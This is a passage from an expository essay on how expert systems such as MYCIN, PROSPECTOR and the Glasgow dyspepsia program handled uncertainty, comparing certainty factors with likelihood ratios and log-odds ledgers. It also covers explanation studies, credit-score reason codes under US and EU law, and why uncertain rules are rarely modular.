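For A and B, MYCIN's formula gives 0.833 + 0.667 × 0.167 = 0.944, which is 1 − 1/18. For A and C, van Melle's formula gives 0.333/0.5 = 0.667, which is 1 − 1/3. He changed the formula because the old one gave unreasonable answers and took up storage, and the change also made it agree with Bayes' rule. In the case that prompted the change, the favourable rules have a combined ratio of 1,000 and the contrary rule has a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, and the new formula gives 0.995, which is 1 − 1/200.

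On this reading, Rule 37's 0.8 means the rule's findings are five times as probable if the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae as if it does not. The number no longer depends on the prior, and a laboratory could check it. The cut-off of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, or about one deciban. By coincidence, that is roughly the smallest weight of evidence Good thought people could perceive.

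The specialist who wrote 0.8 may not have meant a ratio of 5, even though the arithmetic works. MYCIN's formulas would work equally well if each factor were 1 − 1/√λ, and 0.8 would then mean a ratio of 25. Heckerman shows that there are infinitely many possible interpretations. The one he mostly uses, (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), needs a slightly different combining formula and turns 0.8 into a ratio of 9. Someone therefore has to settle the scale before asking the expert for a number. Heckerman suggests asking how common the finding is with and without the disease, or what the finding would raise the disease's probability to if it started at 50%. For A, the answer to the second question should be 86%, or odds of 6. MYCIN's experts had answered neither question, so his formula gives only a possible meaning for their numbers.

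The formula does not fix every problem Adams raised. In his example of the two hypotheses, the likelihood ratios are 2.25 and 16, so the less probable hypothesis still has the higher factor. This happens because a likelihood ratio leaves out the prior.

The findings must also be independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition fails in most problems with more than two possible answers. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft. Among aircraft of any one type, airspeed may be unrelated to the clues about size. But "not this type" covers all the other types together, and if the larger ones are generally faster, size and speed are correlated within that group. MYCIN had the same problem because it had to choose among many organisms.

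The likelihood ratio also accounts for the absence of a finding, which MYCIN's rules left out. If the presence of a finding makes a disease more probable, its absence must make the disease less probable. In the clinic, the absence of A has a ratio of 0.44, or a certainty factor of −0.56. A MYCIN rule that concluded the disease from A would do nothing if A was absent. Someone could add another rule for the absence, but he might forget to, and he could not work out its certainty factor from the first rule's, because the ratio for absence depends on how common A is in each group, and not only on the ratio of 6 between them.

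Shortliffe himself came to accept much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe the theoretical and practical limits of certainty factors and conclude that belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, overcome many of them.

### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN performed as well as experts in the field despite these muddled numbers. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how far its conclusions depended on the exact values. They ran the ten meningitis cases from the group's formal evaluation with every rule's certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, a positive factor could round to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and with two it could round only to 0, 0.5 or 1. They then counted the cases in which the program's list of organisms or its choice of therapy changed.

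| Intervals | Cases (of ten) with a different list of organisms | Cases that also had a different therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The coarsest scale changed nine of the ten lists of organisms, but seven patients would still have received the same therapy. Buchanan and Shortliffe conclude that the rules were not "fine-tuned" and that one could change their factors by 0.2 in either direction.

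This is true of the therapies but less true of the organisms. Rounding to three intervals moves no factor by more than 0.17, yet it changed half of the lists of organisms. The finer scales were also a weak test, because they barely affect the two most common factors, 0.2 and 0.8. Both are points on the scales with ten and five intervals, so rounding left them unchanged, and with four intervals they move by only 0.05. With two intervals, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, so strong evidence is treated as proof and weak evidence is ignored, and the lists of organisms changed most.

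Heckerman suggests that a detailed treatment of uncertainty may not have been critical to MYCIN's performance. The program may still have needed a rough ranking of the evidence. Clancey and Cooper's experiment doesn't settle this, because rounding keeps most strong rules stronger than most weak ones, and they did not shuffle the factors among the rules or give every rule the same factor. They also compared the program with its own earlier output, which measures how stable its answers were, not how often they were right.

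MYCIN's design and task also helped keep its results stable. Buchanan and Shortliffe point out that its chains of rules were short and the conditions often certain, so multiplying the factors along a chain had little effect. Except on a few key questions, a conclusion frequently came from a single rule, and the program had nothing to combine. The therapies were more stable than the diagnoses, probably because one drug acts against many organisms. A program that had to choose among narrower remedies would have had less room for error. Adams also attributed MYCIN's success to short chains and simple hypotheses, and expected the same model to do worse in many other fields. Buchanan and Shortliffe grant that there would have been reason to doubt the model if MYCIN had needed to name the single best diagnosis instead of a group of leading candidates.

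For MYCIN's task, a doctor who read "strongly suggestive evidence" instead of 0.8 probably missed little that affected the treatment. But he could not have learned from either the phrase or the number whether the organism was likely or only dangerous to overlook.

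## Evidence added up as a list of reasons

A doctor could not be sure what MYCIN's 0.8 measured, a problem that a program avoids by storing likelihood ratios. Such a program can also show how much each finding contributed to the conclusion, provided the findings are independent of one another among the ill and among the well. Statisticians call a program that assumes this independence a naive Bayes classifier. Its whole calculation is a sum with one entry for each finding, which is the strongest reason to think that a Bayesian system explains itself.

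### The clinic's ledger

Suppose that a patient in the clinic has all three findings. In natural logarithms, which are the most convenient here, the calculation looks like this:

| Entry | Odds or ratio | Logarithm | Running total | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/9 | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| A present | 6 | +1.79 | −0.41 | 40% |
| B present | 3 | +1.10 | +0.69 | 66.7% |
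| C present | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 50% |

A total of 0 means odds of 1, so the patient is as likely to have the disease as not. The doctor can see that A and B counted for the disease, that C counted against it, and that A mattered most. To find the answer without the test for A, he subtracts 1.79 and gets a probability of 14%. If the test had shown that A was absent, the entry would have been −0.81 and the probability 7%. Lacave and Díez thought an explanation of the reasoning should answer these questions, and the doctor can answer them by hand.

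The ledger is as faithful as MYCIN's printout, because its entries are the numbers the program added. It also shows how much each entry mattered, which a list of rules could not. If the doctor doubts the entry for A, he can check it by counting the patients with A and leave the other entries alone.

The logarithms are less familiar than percentages, but A's contribution in percentage points depends on whether it is counted before or after B. A adds 30 points if it is counted first, raising the probability from 10% to 40%, and 41.7 points if it is counted after B.

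| Findings already entered | Probability before A | Probability after A | Rise in points | Logarithm of A's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 30.0 | 1.79 |
| B | 25% | 66.7% | 41.7 | 1.79 |
| C | 5.3% | 25% | 19.7 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 14.3% | 50% | 35.7 | 1.79 |

The odds grow sixfold in every row, but a sixfold increase moves the probability much more in the middle of the scale than near 0% or 100%. So if one doctor reads "A added 30 points" and another reads "A added 41.7" about the same patient, the first may think A is weaker evidence than the second does.

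Averaging over every order in which the findings could arrive can give each finding a single figure in percentage points. SHAP, a popular method for explaining machine-learning predictions, is based on this idea. For our patient the averages are 32.1 points for A, 19.3 for B and −11.4 for C, which add up to the 40-point rise from 10% to 50%. This method treats the three findings alike, but the figures would change in a clinic where more of the patients were ill, and nobody could check them by counting patients with A. The logarithms need no averaging and would be the same in both clinics.

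### Peirce's balance of reasons

Peirce gave the argument for using logarithms in 1878. He started from two independent methods of answering yes-or-no questions, one right 81% of the time and the other 93%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. He then looked for a quantity to measure the strength of belief. It should be zero when the odds are even, grow without limit as certainty approaches, and add up when independent arguments support the same conclusion. The logarithm of the odds meets all three conditions, and Peirce thought no other quantity met the last. One would then add up the arguments for a conclusion and subtract those against it, a procedure he called "balancing reasons".

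His sum has no entry for the prior, so it gives the right odds for a particular answer only if yes and no were equally probable to begin with. Good's version removes this restriction by adding the initial log-odds as a separate entry. Karl Popper had listed conditions that any measure of how far evidence supports a theory should satisfy. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, Good showed in 1960 that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity both sums use for evidence, satisfies a slightly modified version of those conditions.

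Peirce himself then attacked the balance of reasons. Suppose someone has taken a bean from a bag and hidden it, and a second person tries to guess its colour by drawing beans from the bag, putting each one back. If the first twenty are black, the guesser becomes fairly confident that the hidden bean is black too. After 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, the hidden bean is about equally likely to be either colour. Yet black leads by twenty in both cases, so a person who counted each draw as one reason would be equally confident in both. Peirce concluded that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and another for the amount of knowledge behind it.

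The ledger partly meets this objection. Our patient's total is 0, and so is the total for an unexamined patient in a clinic where half of the patients are ill, but our patient's ledger lists three findings and the other lists none. Neither ledger shows how much data an entry is based on. If six of ten ill patients and nine of ninety well ones have A, the entry is +1.79. It would be the same if the clinic had counted 600 of 1,000 and 900 of 9,000, though a few unusual patients could easily have produced the smaller counts. MYCIN's rules had no place for a second number to record the amount of data, and neither does a ledger of this kind.

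### PROSPECTOR's two numbers

PROSPECTOR, a 1970s program that advised geologists looking for mineral deposits, combined rules with likelihood ratios. Each rule had two ratios, one for when its condition was present and one for when it was absent. For A in the clinic, they would be 6 and 0.44. A single ratio doesn't determine how common a finding is in each group, but the pair does. Only a finding present in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well gives both 6 and 0.44. A geologist's rule therefore had a definite meaning, and its numbers did not have to come from a table of past cases, which hardly existed for ore deposits.

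But the numbers an expert gives often contradict each other. An expert may say that a finding's presence multiplies the odds by 6 and that its absence makes no difference, which is impossible. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976), the source of PROSPECTOR's method, highlights the changes needed to handle such inconsistencies.

One of these changes concerns conditions that the user is unsure about. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that A is present. In the clinic as a whole, 15% of patients have A, so if the doctor put the chance at 15%, the probability of the disease should stay at its prior of 10%. If A is certainly present, the probability is 40%. PROSPECTOR draws a straight line between these two points, which gives 22.4% for a 50% chance of A. A's entry in the ledger shrinks from +1.79 to +0.95.

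For a probability of A below 15%, the program uses a separate line, which falls to a disease probability of 4.7% when A is certainly absent. If all the numbers are consistent, the two lines form a single straight one. If the expert had instead said that 30% of patients have A, a single line would give the disease a probability of 15.3% before anyone had examined the patient. With two lines meeting at the prior, the program starts from 10% whatever figure the expert gives for A, so the contradiction has no effect until evidence arrives.

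Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) tested the accuracy of PROSPECTOR's method by comparing it with exact answers on small artificial networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. Their paper, *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, is another from the 1980s that went online much later. They generated 800 networks but discarded all except 139, mostly because the rest contained patterns that the method could not represent, such as two findings that each support the conclusion but together count against it. On networks with such patterns, the error often exceeded 0.5. On the 139 they kept, the average error in the probability was only about 0.02, and the largest error for each network averaged between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how they had generated the evidence.

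In one example from Yadrick and colleagues, two findings are each present half the time, independently of each other. The conclusion has a probability of 10% with neither finding, 50% with one and 90% with both. Learning only that one particular finding is present raises the probability from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 7/3. Multiplying the odds by 7/3 for each finding gives 84% instead of the correct 90%, because findings that are independent in the population need not be independent among the cases where the conclusion is true. A ledger for this case would correctly list the steps PROSPECTOR took, but the total would be wrong. Yadrick and colleagues also found that the error grew as the link between evidence and conclusion got stronger.

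### Evidence for and against an ulcer

The program that came closest to using the ledger in practice was from Glasgow. Between 1974 and 1987, doctors at a hospital there used a structured questionnaire to record the symptoms of 1,540 patients with dyspepsia, a broad term for persistent trouble with digestion. *A database on dyspepsia* (Crean, Holden and colleagues, 1994) reports that the most common main diagnosis was duodenal ulcer, at 26%, followed by functional dyspepsia (symptoms without a visible cause), at 22%. Figures like these replace an expert's guess at the prior, so a ledger for duodenal ulcer among these patients would start at −1.05.

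David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and Robin Knill-Jones, a physician, described the group's approach in 1984. Their system gave each answer to the questionnaire a weight, listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and added up each side. For the patient in our clinic, the evidence for the disease is 2.89, the evidence against it is 0.69, and the balance of 2.20 cancels the prior. A doctor can disagree with individual items in this display, for instance by crossing out a symptom he thinks the patient exaggerated.

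Horvitz and Heckerman name the Glasgow system as one of the few that had correctly used a well-understood measure of change in belief. The Glasgow group went on to develop it for several years. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues (1987) derive an index that estimates the chance of an ulcer from 14 simple questions. In *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)*, Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues (1988) outline the testing of a full computer-based aid.

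Stomach symptoms overlap a lot, so adding up their separate weights would count some evidence twice. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones therefore adjusted the weights with logistic regression, a statistical method that chooses all the weights together so that their sum fits the recorded diagnoses. This usually shrinks the entries for overlapping symptoms. The adjusted entries still add up, and the doctor reads them the same way, but their meaning changes slightly because each one depends on which other symptoms are in the questionnaire. One can check the clinic's +1.79 for A by counting the patients with A, but checking an adjusted weight requires fitting the whole model again.

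### Norton's measure of effect

Norton (1986), in *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems*, argued that the likelihood ratio was the wrong number to show a user because it measures the effect a finding could have, not the effect it has had. His system, GBI, stored probabilities for overlapping groups of related events. One example was whether a driver gets a ticket after an accident. Impairment makes a ticket much more likely, but if the program has learned nothing new about the driver, his possible impairment does not explain why the probability of a ticket has just changed.

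Norton's measure of the effect of evidence E on a hypothesis H multiplies three quantities:

Effect = [P(H and E) − P(H) × P(E)] × [change in P(H)] × [change in P(E)]

The first bracket is positive if H and E tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The other two are the amounts by which the probabilities of H and E have changed. Norton's formula has the two properties he wanted. The effect of E on H equals the effect of H on E, and the effect of E equals the effect of not-E, because when one becomes more probable the other becomes less probable by the same amount.

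For the patient with all three findings, the effects are 0.0153 for A, 0.0109 for B and −0.0046 for C. Their order and signs match those in the ledger. GBI used the measure to choose what to mention, and then filled in a template. In one of Norton's examples, a user learns that a ticket became less probable because the driver was less likely to be impaired. A version for the people who build the system adds that the probability of a ticket fell from 9% to 6%, and that of impairment from 5% to 1%.

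He also rejected PROSPECTOR's ratio because it treats evidence for and against unequally. Evidence in favour has a ratio anywhere from 1 to infinity, while evidence against has to fit between 0 and 1, so a program looking for the largest number would neglect the evidence against. Taking the ratio's logarithm solves this problem, since ratios of 6 and 1/6 become +1.79 and −1.79.

His own formula also has a defect that the ledger avoids. If one finding doubles the odds of the disease and another halves them, P(H) ends where it began, so the formula gives both findings an effect of zero. A doctor who asked why a worrying test result had made no difference would not be told that another result had cancelled it. Norton also concedes that, because of the symmetry, GBI may attribute a rise in the probability that the car was faulty to a ticket having become more likely, when the information had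 travelled in the opposite direction. To prevent this, someone has to tell the program which events cause which.

His distinction between possible and actual effect still helps when the user is unsure about a finding, as with the doctor who thought A had a 50% chance of being present. PROSPECTOR's entry of +0.95 already reflects that doubt. Once a finding is certain, its possible and actual effects are the same, so the logarithm of the ratio is enough.

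### What users do with the entries

None of this shows that people understand the entries. Machine learning researchers have returned to weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposes it as a way to bring a program's explanations closer to those people give each other. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, develops a method and reports a study of ten users.

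People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and they do it in several small steps. The method copies this by ruling out one group of answers at a time when there are many. It might show the evidence for a viral over a bacterial disease, and then the evidence for flu over the other viral diseases. Each step has its own tally, which lists the prior separately from the findings because people, including experts, tend to neglect priors when they judge a probability.

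The ten participants worked with machine learning for a living, but before they started, they rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the method to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories by 59 features, such as length and number of links. Most answered the questions correctly, and seven correctly answered the part that required following the steps by which the model ruled out categories.

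Participants had the most trouble with the prior. Seven of the ten struggled with it, the group spent a third of its tutorial time on it, and most participants ignored it or used it wrongly. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The difficulty with priors is a problem for the ledger, because the prior of −2.20 is its largest entry. Someone who skipped it would add up A, B and C, get +2.20, and conclude that the patient had a 90% chance of being ill.

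Ten people are too few for statistical analysis, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody in the study used a different kind of explanation for comparison. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees rather than adding up weights of evidence. For such models, the method fits a simpler statistical model to the predictions and takes the weights from that. The weights therefore describe the simpler model, and they explain the original only to the extent that the two models match.

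In a later, larger experiment, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. A naive Bayes model supplied weights of evidence for six features, including age and location. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer.

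| Measure | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Departed from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People who could compare the evidence on every price were somewhat better at judging how sure to be, and they took no longer. They were also much less likely to accept the model's wrong predictions. But Le and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the model was wrong about half of the houses. If the percentages in the table held for a model that was right nine times in ten, hiding its answer and showing all the evidence would lead people to reject a correct prediction in about 6 more cases per hundred and to accept a wrong one in only about 2 fewer.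 All three groups saw weights of evidence, so the experiment compares ways of presenting them and doesn't test whether they are better than another kind of explanation or none.

For one house that had sold for a high price, every entry for a medium price was positive, and all the participants who could see the evidence for each price chose medium. A list of reasons is persuasive whether or not the model is right, and these participants had no way to tell whether it was.

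Le and colleagues do suggest one use for the list that a bare probability does not have. A program that examines photographs for skin cancer might give a lot of weight to dense hair. A clinician who knows that the hair is irrelevant can multiply that entry by zero and add up the rest.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, also gave people evidence for and against hypotheses instead of a recommendation, and found no significant improvement in their decisions. The participants paid only limited attention to the evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that when radiologists combined an AI system's predictions with their own evidence, they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of that evidence, which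 amounts to counting the overlap twice.

Clinicians may not want exact weights. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians compared checklists in which every item counts one point with scores in which items have different weights, such as 3 or 5. Twelve preferred the checklists, one preferred the weighted scores and five had no preference. Some commented that the weighted scores would require mental arithmetic or a computer, which makes them less reliable under time pressure. The paper's own system produced the checklists, so the comparison was not neutral, but the complaint about arithmetic is believable. In our clinic, a checklist would give one point for A and one for B. Patients with A but not B would score the same as patients with B but not A, although 25% of the first group and 13% of the second are ill.

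### Credit scores and the reasons the law requires

Lenders have used sums of this kind for decades, and United States law requires them to turn the sums into reasons. A credit scorecard divides each characteristic of an applicant, such as time at their current address, into ranges and assigns points to each range. The points are usually logarithms of odds, rescaled for convenience so that, for example, every 20 points double the odds of repayment. The lender adds up the points and rejects applicants whose total falls below a cut-off.

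The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the principal ones, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In practice, the lender's program calculates how many points the applicant lost on each characteristic, ranks the losses and prints a standard phrase, known as a reason code, for each of the largest.

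The number of points somebody lost depends on the baseline he is compared with. In the clinic, the baseline was a patient who had not been tested for A, so an untested finding had an entry of zero. One could also compare the patient with someone who lacks the finding. A's contribution would then be 1.79 + 0.81, or 2.60, and B's would be 1.10 + 0.69, or 1.79. On a loan application every box has an answer, so there is no natural baseline, and the lender has to choose one.

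The commentary describes two acceptable baselines. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. Some lenders might think of using the highest possible score. The following applicant, who is invented, has 185 points where the cut-off is 200:

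| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Loss against the maximum | Loss against all applicants | Loss against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | **40** | 15 | 2 |
| Card balances | 45 | 30 | **20** | 5 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 15 | 10 | **9** |
| Time in present job | 50 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 185 | 95 | 50 | 20 |

Each baseline puts a different reason first. The payment record comes first against a perfect applicant, because it has the most points to lose. Card balances come first against the average applicant, whose balances are much lower. Length of residence comes first against people who only just passed, because their payment records are about as poor as this applicant's but they have lived longer at their address. The scorecard, the applicant, the total and the arithmetic are the same in all three columns. If the lender prints only two reasons,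 length of residence comes first on the notice under the last baseline and is missing under the other two.

Each list is a correct answer to a question, so the reasons are still not arbitrary. I don't think the comparison with people who barely passed should be called "objective", but it is the most relevant one for an applicant who wonders why others got a loan and he did not.

 

The American rules require lenders to report their reasons faithfully, but not to justify them. According to the commentary, a lender must give factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one because it sounds odd. If it refused the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it must state that in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see what his car has to do with repaying debts. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against him. It can write "length of residence" without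 adding whether he had moved too recently. The applicant therefore learns about as much as the doctor who read MYCIN's rule on tetracycline without being told about the drug's effect on teeth.

In 2026 this duty still rests on the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, explained this in circulars in 2022 and 2023. A lender could not use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons, nor could it pick the nearest phrase from a sample form if that phrase did not reflect the real reason. The circulars only interpreted the duty, so it does not depend on them. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned other matters, such as how to treat policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

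In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

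By this standard, sending an applicant the whole scorecard might well fail, although it would be a complete and faithful account. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is easy to work out from a sum. The applicant in the table needed 15 more points. He could have gained them with a better payment record, lower card balances or the longest period of residence on the scorecard, which is worth exactly 15 points more than his own. A longer time in his job would not have been enough, since it would have added at most 10. To tell him this, the lender needs only his points, the scorecard and the cut-off, and does not have to choose anyone to compare him with.

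## When a rule's strength depends on what else is known

In the clinic's ledger, finding A has an entry of +1.79 whether or not the patient also has B. The entry can stay fixed because A and B are independent among the ill and among the well. But symptoms of the same disease often overlap, and fixed entries can then add up to a wrong total even if each is correct on its own.

### Adding a rule and keeping the others true

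Builders of rule-based programs often claimed that one could add or delete a rule without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz quote Randall Davis, who suggested demonstrating this by removing rules one after another. Many rule-based programs will keep behaving reasonably, he said, whereas removing an arbitrary procedure from an ordinary program will usually cripple it.

Heckerman and Horvitz accept this, but they point out that it concerns only the text of the rules, and call it syntactic modularity. To guarantee that the remaining rules are still correct, the rules also need semantic modularity, which means that a rule's meaning and strength stay the same whatever else is known.

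Rules that are certain have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, regardless of how we learned that they were parallel or what we learn about them later. Only rules without exceptions have both properties, so MYCIN's rule on tetracycline does not, because a doctor may need to break it to save a child's life.

An uncertain rule leaves its conclusion open, and other evidence can change how much the rule should count. Suppose an urn holds either two black balls and one white or two white balls and one black. Someone draws two balls without replacing the first, and the second is black. If the first was also black, the second proves that the urn held two black balls. If the first was white, the second only doubles the odds that it did. The strength of the rule "if the second ball is black, the urn held two black balls" therefore depends on the color of the first ball.

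Heckerman and Horvitz state the requirement formally. If CF(H, E, e) is the certainty factor that evidence E should have for hypothesis H when one already knows e, then a modular rule must satisfy

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, nothing else)

for any e that might come up. They report that weights like MYCIN's meet this requirement only if the findings are independent of one another both when H is true and when it is false, the condition that failed in the aircraft example. They conclude that uncertain rules are rarely modular, so one can't learn a rule's strength by reading it in isolation.

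The mathematics doesn't prove that the condition is rarely met. Heckerman and Horvitz find it difficult to imagine a field that meets it, but they did not count the rules that break it in a working program. Some violations will be too small to matter, and when a conclusion rests on only one rule, there is no other rule for it to overlap with. The harm done by fixed strengths therefore depends on the case.

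### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a nurse at the clinic tests for A and writes the result on a form, and a clerk copies it onto the patient's chart. One rule infers the disease from A on the form and another infers it from A on the chart, each with a ratio of 6. Each rule is correct by itself, since 40% of the patients with A on the form have the disease, and so do 40% of those with A on the chart. But a program that applies both rules multiplies the prior odds of 1/9 by 6 twice, which gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%. The right answer is still 40%, because the chart only repeats the form and so has a ratio of 1 once the form is known.

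A careful programmer would notice a copied result. Overlapping symptoms cause a milder version of the same error that is harder to spot. Imagine a finding D that is exactly as common as A, present in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, and that tends to occur in the same people. Of 1,000 patients:

| Findings | Ill | Well | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 48 | 36 | 57.1% |
| A only | 12 | 54 | 18.2% |
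| D only | 12 | 54 | 18.2% |
| Neither | 28 | 756 | 3.6% |

If nobody has tested for A, D has a ratio of 6. Among patients with A, 80% of the ill and 40% of the well have D, so its ratio is 2. Among patients without A, the figures are 30% and 6.7%, so the ratio is 4.5. All three ratios are correct measures of D's strength. If a program always uses 6, it calculates an 80% chance of illness for a patient with both findings, when the correct figure is 57%.

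This also makes it unclear how to divide the credit between the findings. Having both multiplies the odds by 12. If the doctor enters A first, A accounts for a factor of 6 and D for a factor of 2. If he enters D first, the factors are swapped. Taking logarithms made the order irrelevant when the findings were independent, but it doesn't help here. Averaging over the two orders gives each finding a factor of about 3.5, but this is only a convention for sharing the credit and isn't the strength of either finding in any group of patients in the table.

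### One cause explains away another

Heckerman and Horvitz's best-known example is a story by Kim and Pearl. Mr Holmes gets a phone call from his neighbour, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm has gone off. Holmes is about to rush home when he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the way, he hears a radio report of an earthquake.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a burglary on any given day and an independent 10% chance of an earthquake, that either one always sets off the alarm, and that nothing else does. In 1,000 days there will be 100 burglaries and 100 earthquakes, with both on 10 of the days, so the alarm sounds on 190 days. There is a burglary on 100 of these, or 52.6%. Once Holmes learns of the earthquake, only the 100 days with earthquakes matter, and there is a burglary on 10 of them, so the probability of a burglary falls back to 10%. The earthquake accounts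 for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. Researchers call this "explaining away".

A rule for inferring a burglary from the alarm would need a ratio of 10 if Holmes knows nothing about earthquakes, 1 if he knows there was one, and infinity if he knows there wasn't. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because the right ratio for that rule also depends on what Holmes knows. Before he hears about the alarm, it should be 1, because earthquakes have nothing to do with burglars. Afterwards, it should be 0.1, to bring the odds down from 10/9 to 1/9. If the programmer chooses 1, Holmes will still be 52.6% sure of a burglary after hearing about both the alarm and the earthquake. If the programmer chooses 0.1, news of an earthquake will lower the probability of a burglary from 10% to 1.1% even when Holmes knows nothing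 about the alarm. Any ratio in between is wrong in both situations.

Chains of rules can move a probability in the wrong direction. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a hypothetical rule that infers appendicitis from peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, with a certainty factor of 0.7. Suppose a patient also has vaginal bleeding. The bleeding makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy more likely, which makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule raises the probability of appendicitis. That probability should fall, because a ruptured ectopic pregnancy would explain the peritonitis.

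Rules can handle such cases if they have enough conditions. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, write out four rules for burglary, one for each combination of phone call and radio report. The rule for a call without a report has a certainty factor of 0.8, and the rule for a call with a report has 0.1. These rules behave correctly, but nobody reading them would learn that earthquakes set off alarms. The number of rules also grows quickly. If the radio report is garbled and Holmes has to work out what happened from ten yes-or-no clues, each of the 1,024 combinations of clues needs two rules, one for when the neighbour has phoned and one for when she hasn't.

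### An argument by email in 1976

MYCIN's builders had argued about this ten years earlier, in messages that Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Victor Yu was writing the program's meningitis rules and gave many of them certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, below the program's cut-off of 0.2. None of these rules could establish anything alone, but three with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.27, which is enough. Shortliffe approved, because doctors also collect many small clues before deciding whether to treat for an organism.

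Clancey objected on 27 February that he did not see how a rule too weak to establish anything could be a piece of knowledge in its own right. He suspected that Yu's rules were fragments of larger ones, and that nobody could give a fragment a number without knowing the rest of the case. A doctor who saw all the clues together might not add them up and might instead ask why anyone had given the patient corticosteroids.

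In the same message, Clancey reported that Yu had considered merging the rules but thought there would then be far too many, since each combination of clues would need its own. Yu replied on 29 February that he didn't believe he had ever given this as his reason. He had kept the conditions separate because he thought they were independent, and because separate rules covered subtle clinical situations he would otherwise have missed. Clancey answered that he had heard about the large set of rules from a colleague. The worry was justified, whoever first raised it, because Holmes's clues have 1,024 combinations.

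Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, feared that a doctor in Boston would no longer be able to add a meningitis rule without disrupting Yu's. Yu replied that adding rules to MYCIN had always been easy, but justifying them was hard, especially once the program started recommending the wrong treatment. Heckerman and Horvitz later drew a similar distinction between the two kinds of modularity.

By 3 March Clancey had changed his mind about what was wrong. He wrote a memo with three rules for deciding whether to take an umbrella:

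- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

He thought each rule was right on its own. With all three conditions true, MYCIN's arithmetic gave −0.71, but he would have said 0.5. Clouds and forecasts of this kind mean little in winter, when they are common, but he would take them seriously in summer. Van Melle's later formula would have given a worse result, −0.88.

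Clancey now thought that the problem affected all rules, whatever their strength. He suspected that weak rules were more likely to be independent, because an author who saw that a clue would be useful in combination with others would have given it a higher number. He considered rules modular only if, for every set that could apply together, the combined factor was the one the expert would give to a single rule with all their conditions. Checking this takes a lot of work, since ten rules form 1,013 sets of two or more. In the messages, Yu asserted that his conditions were independent and Clancey doubted it, but neither gave figures from patients.

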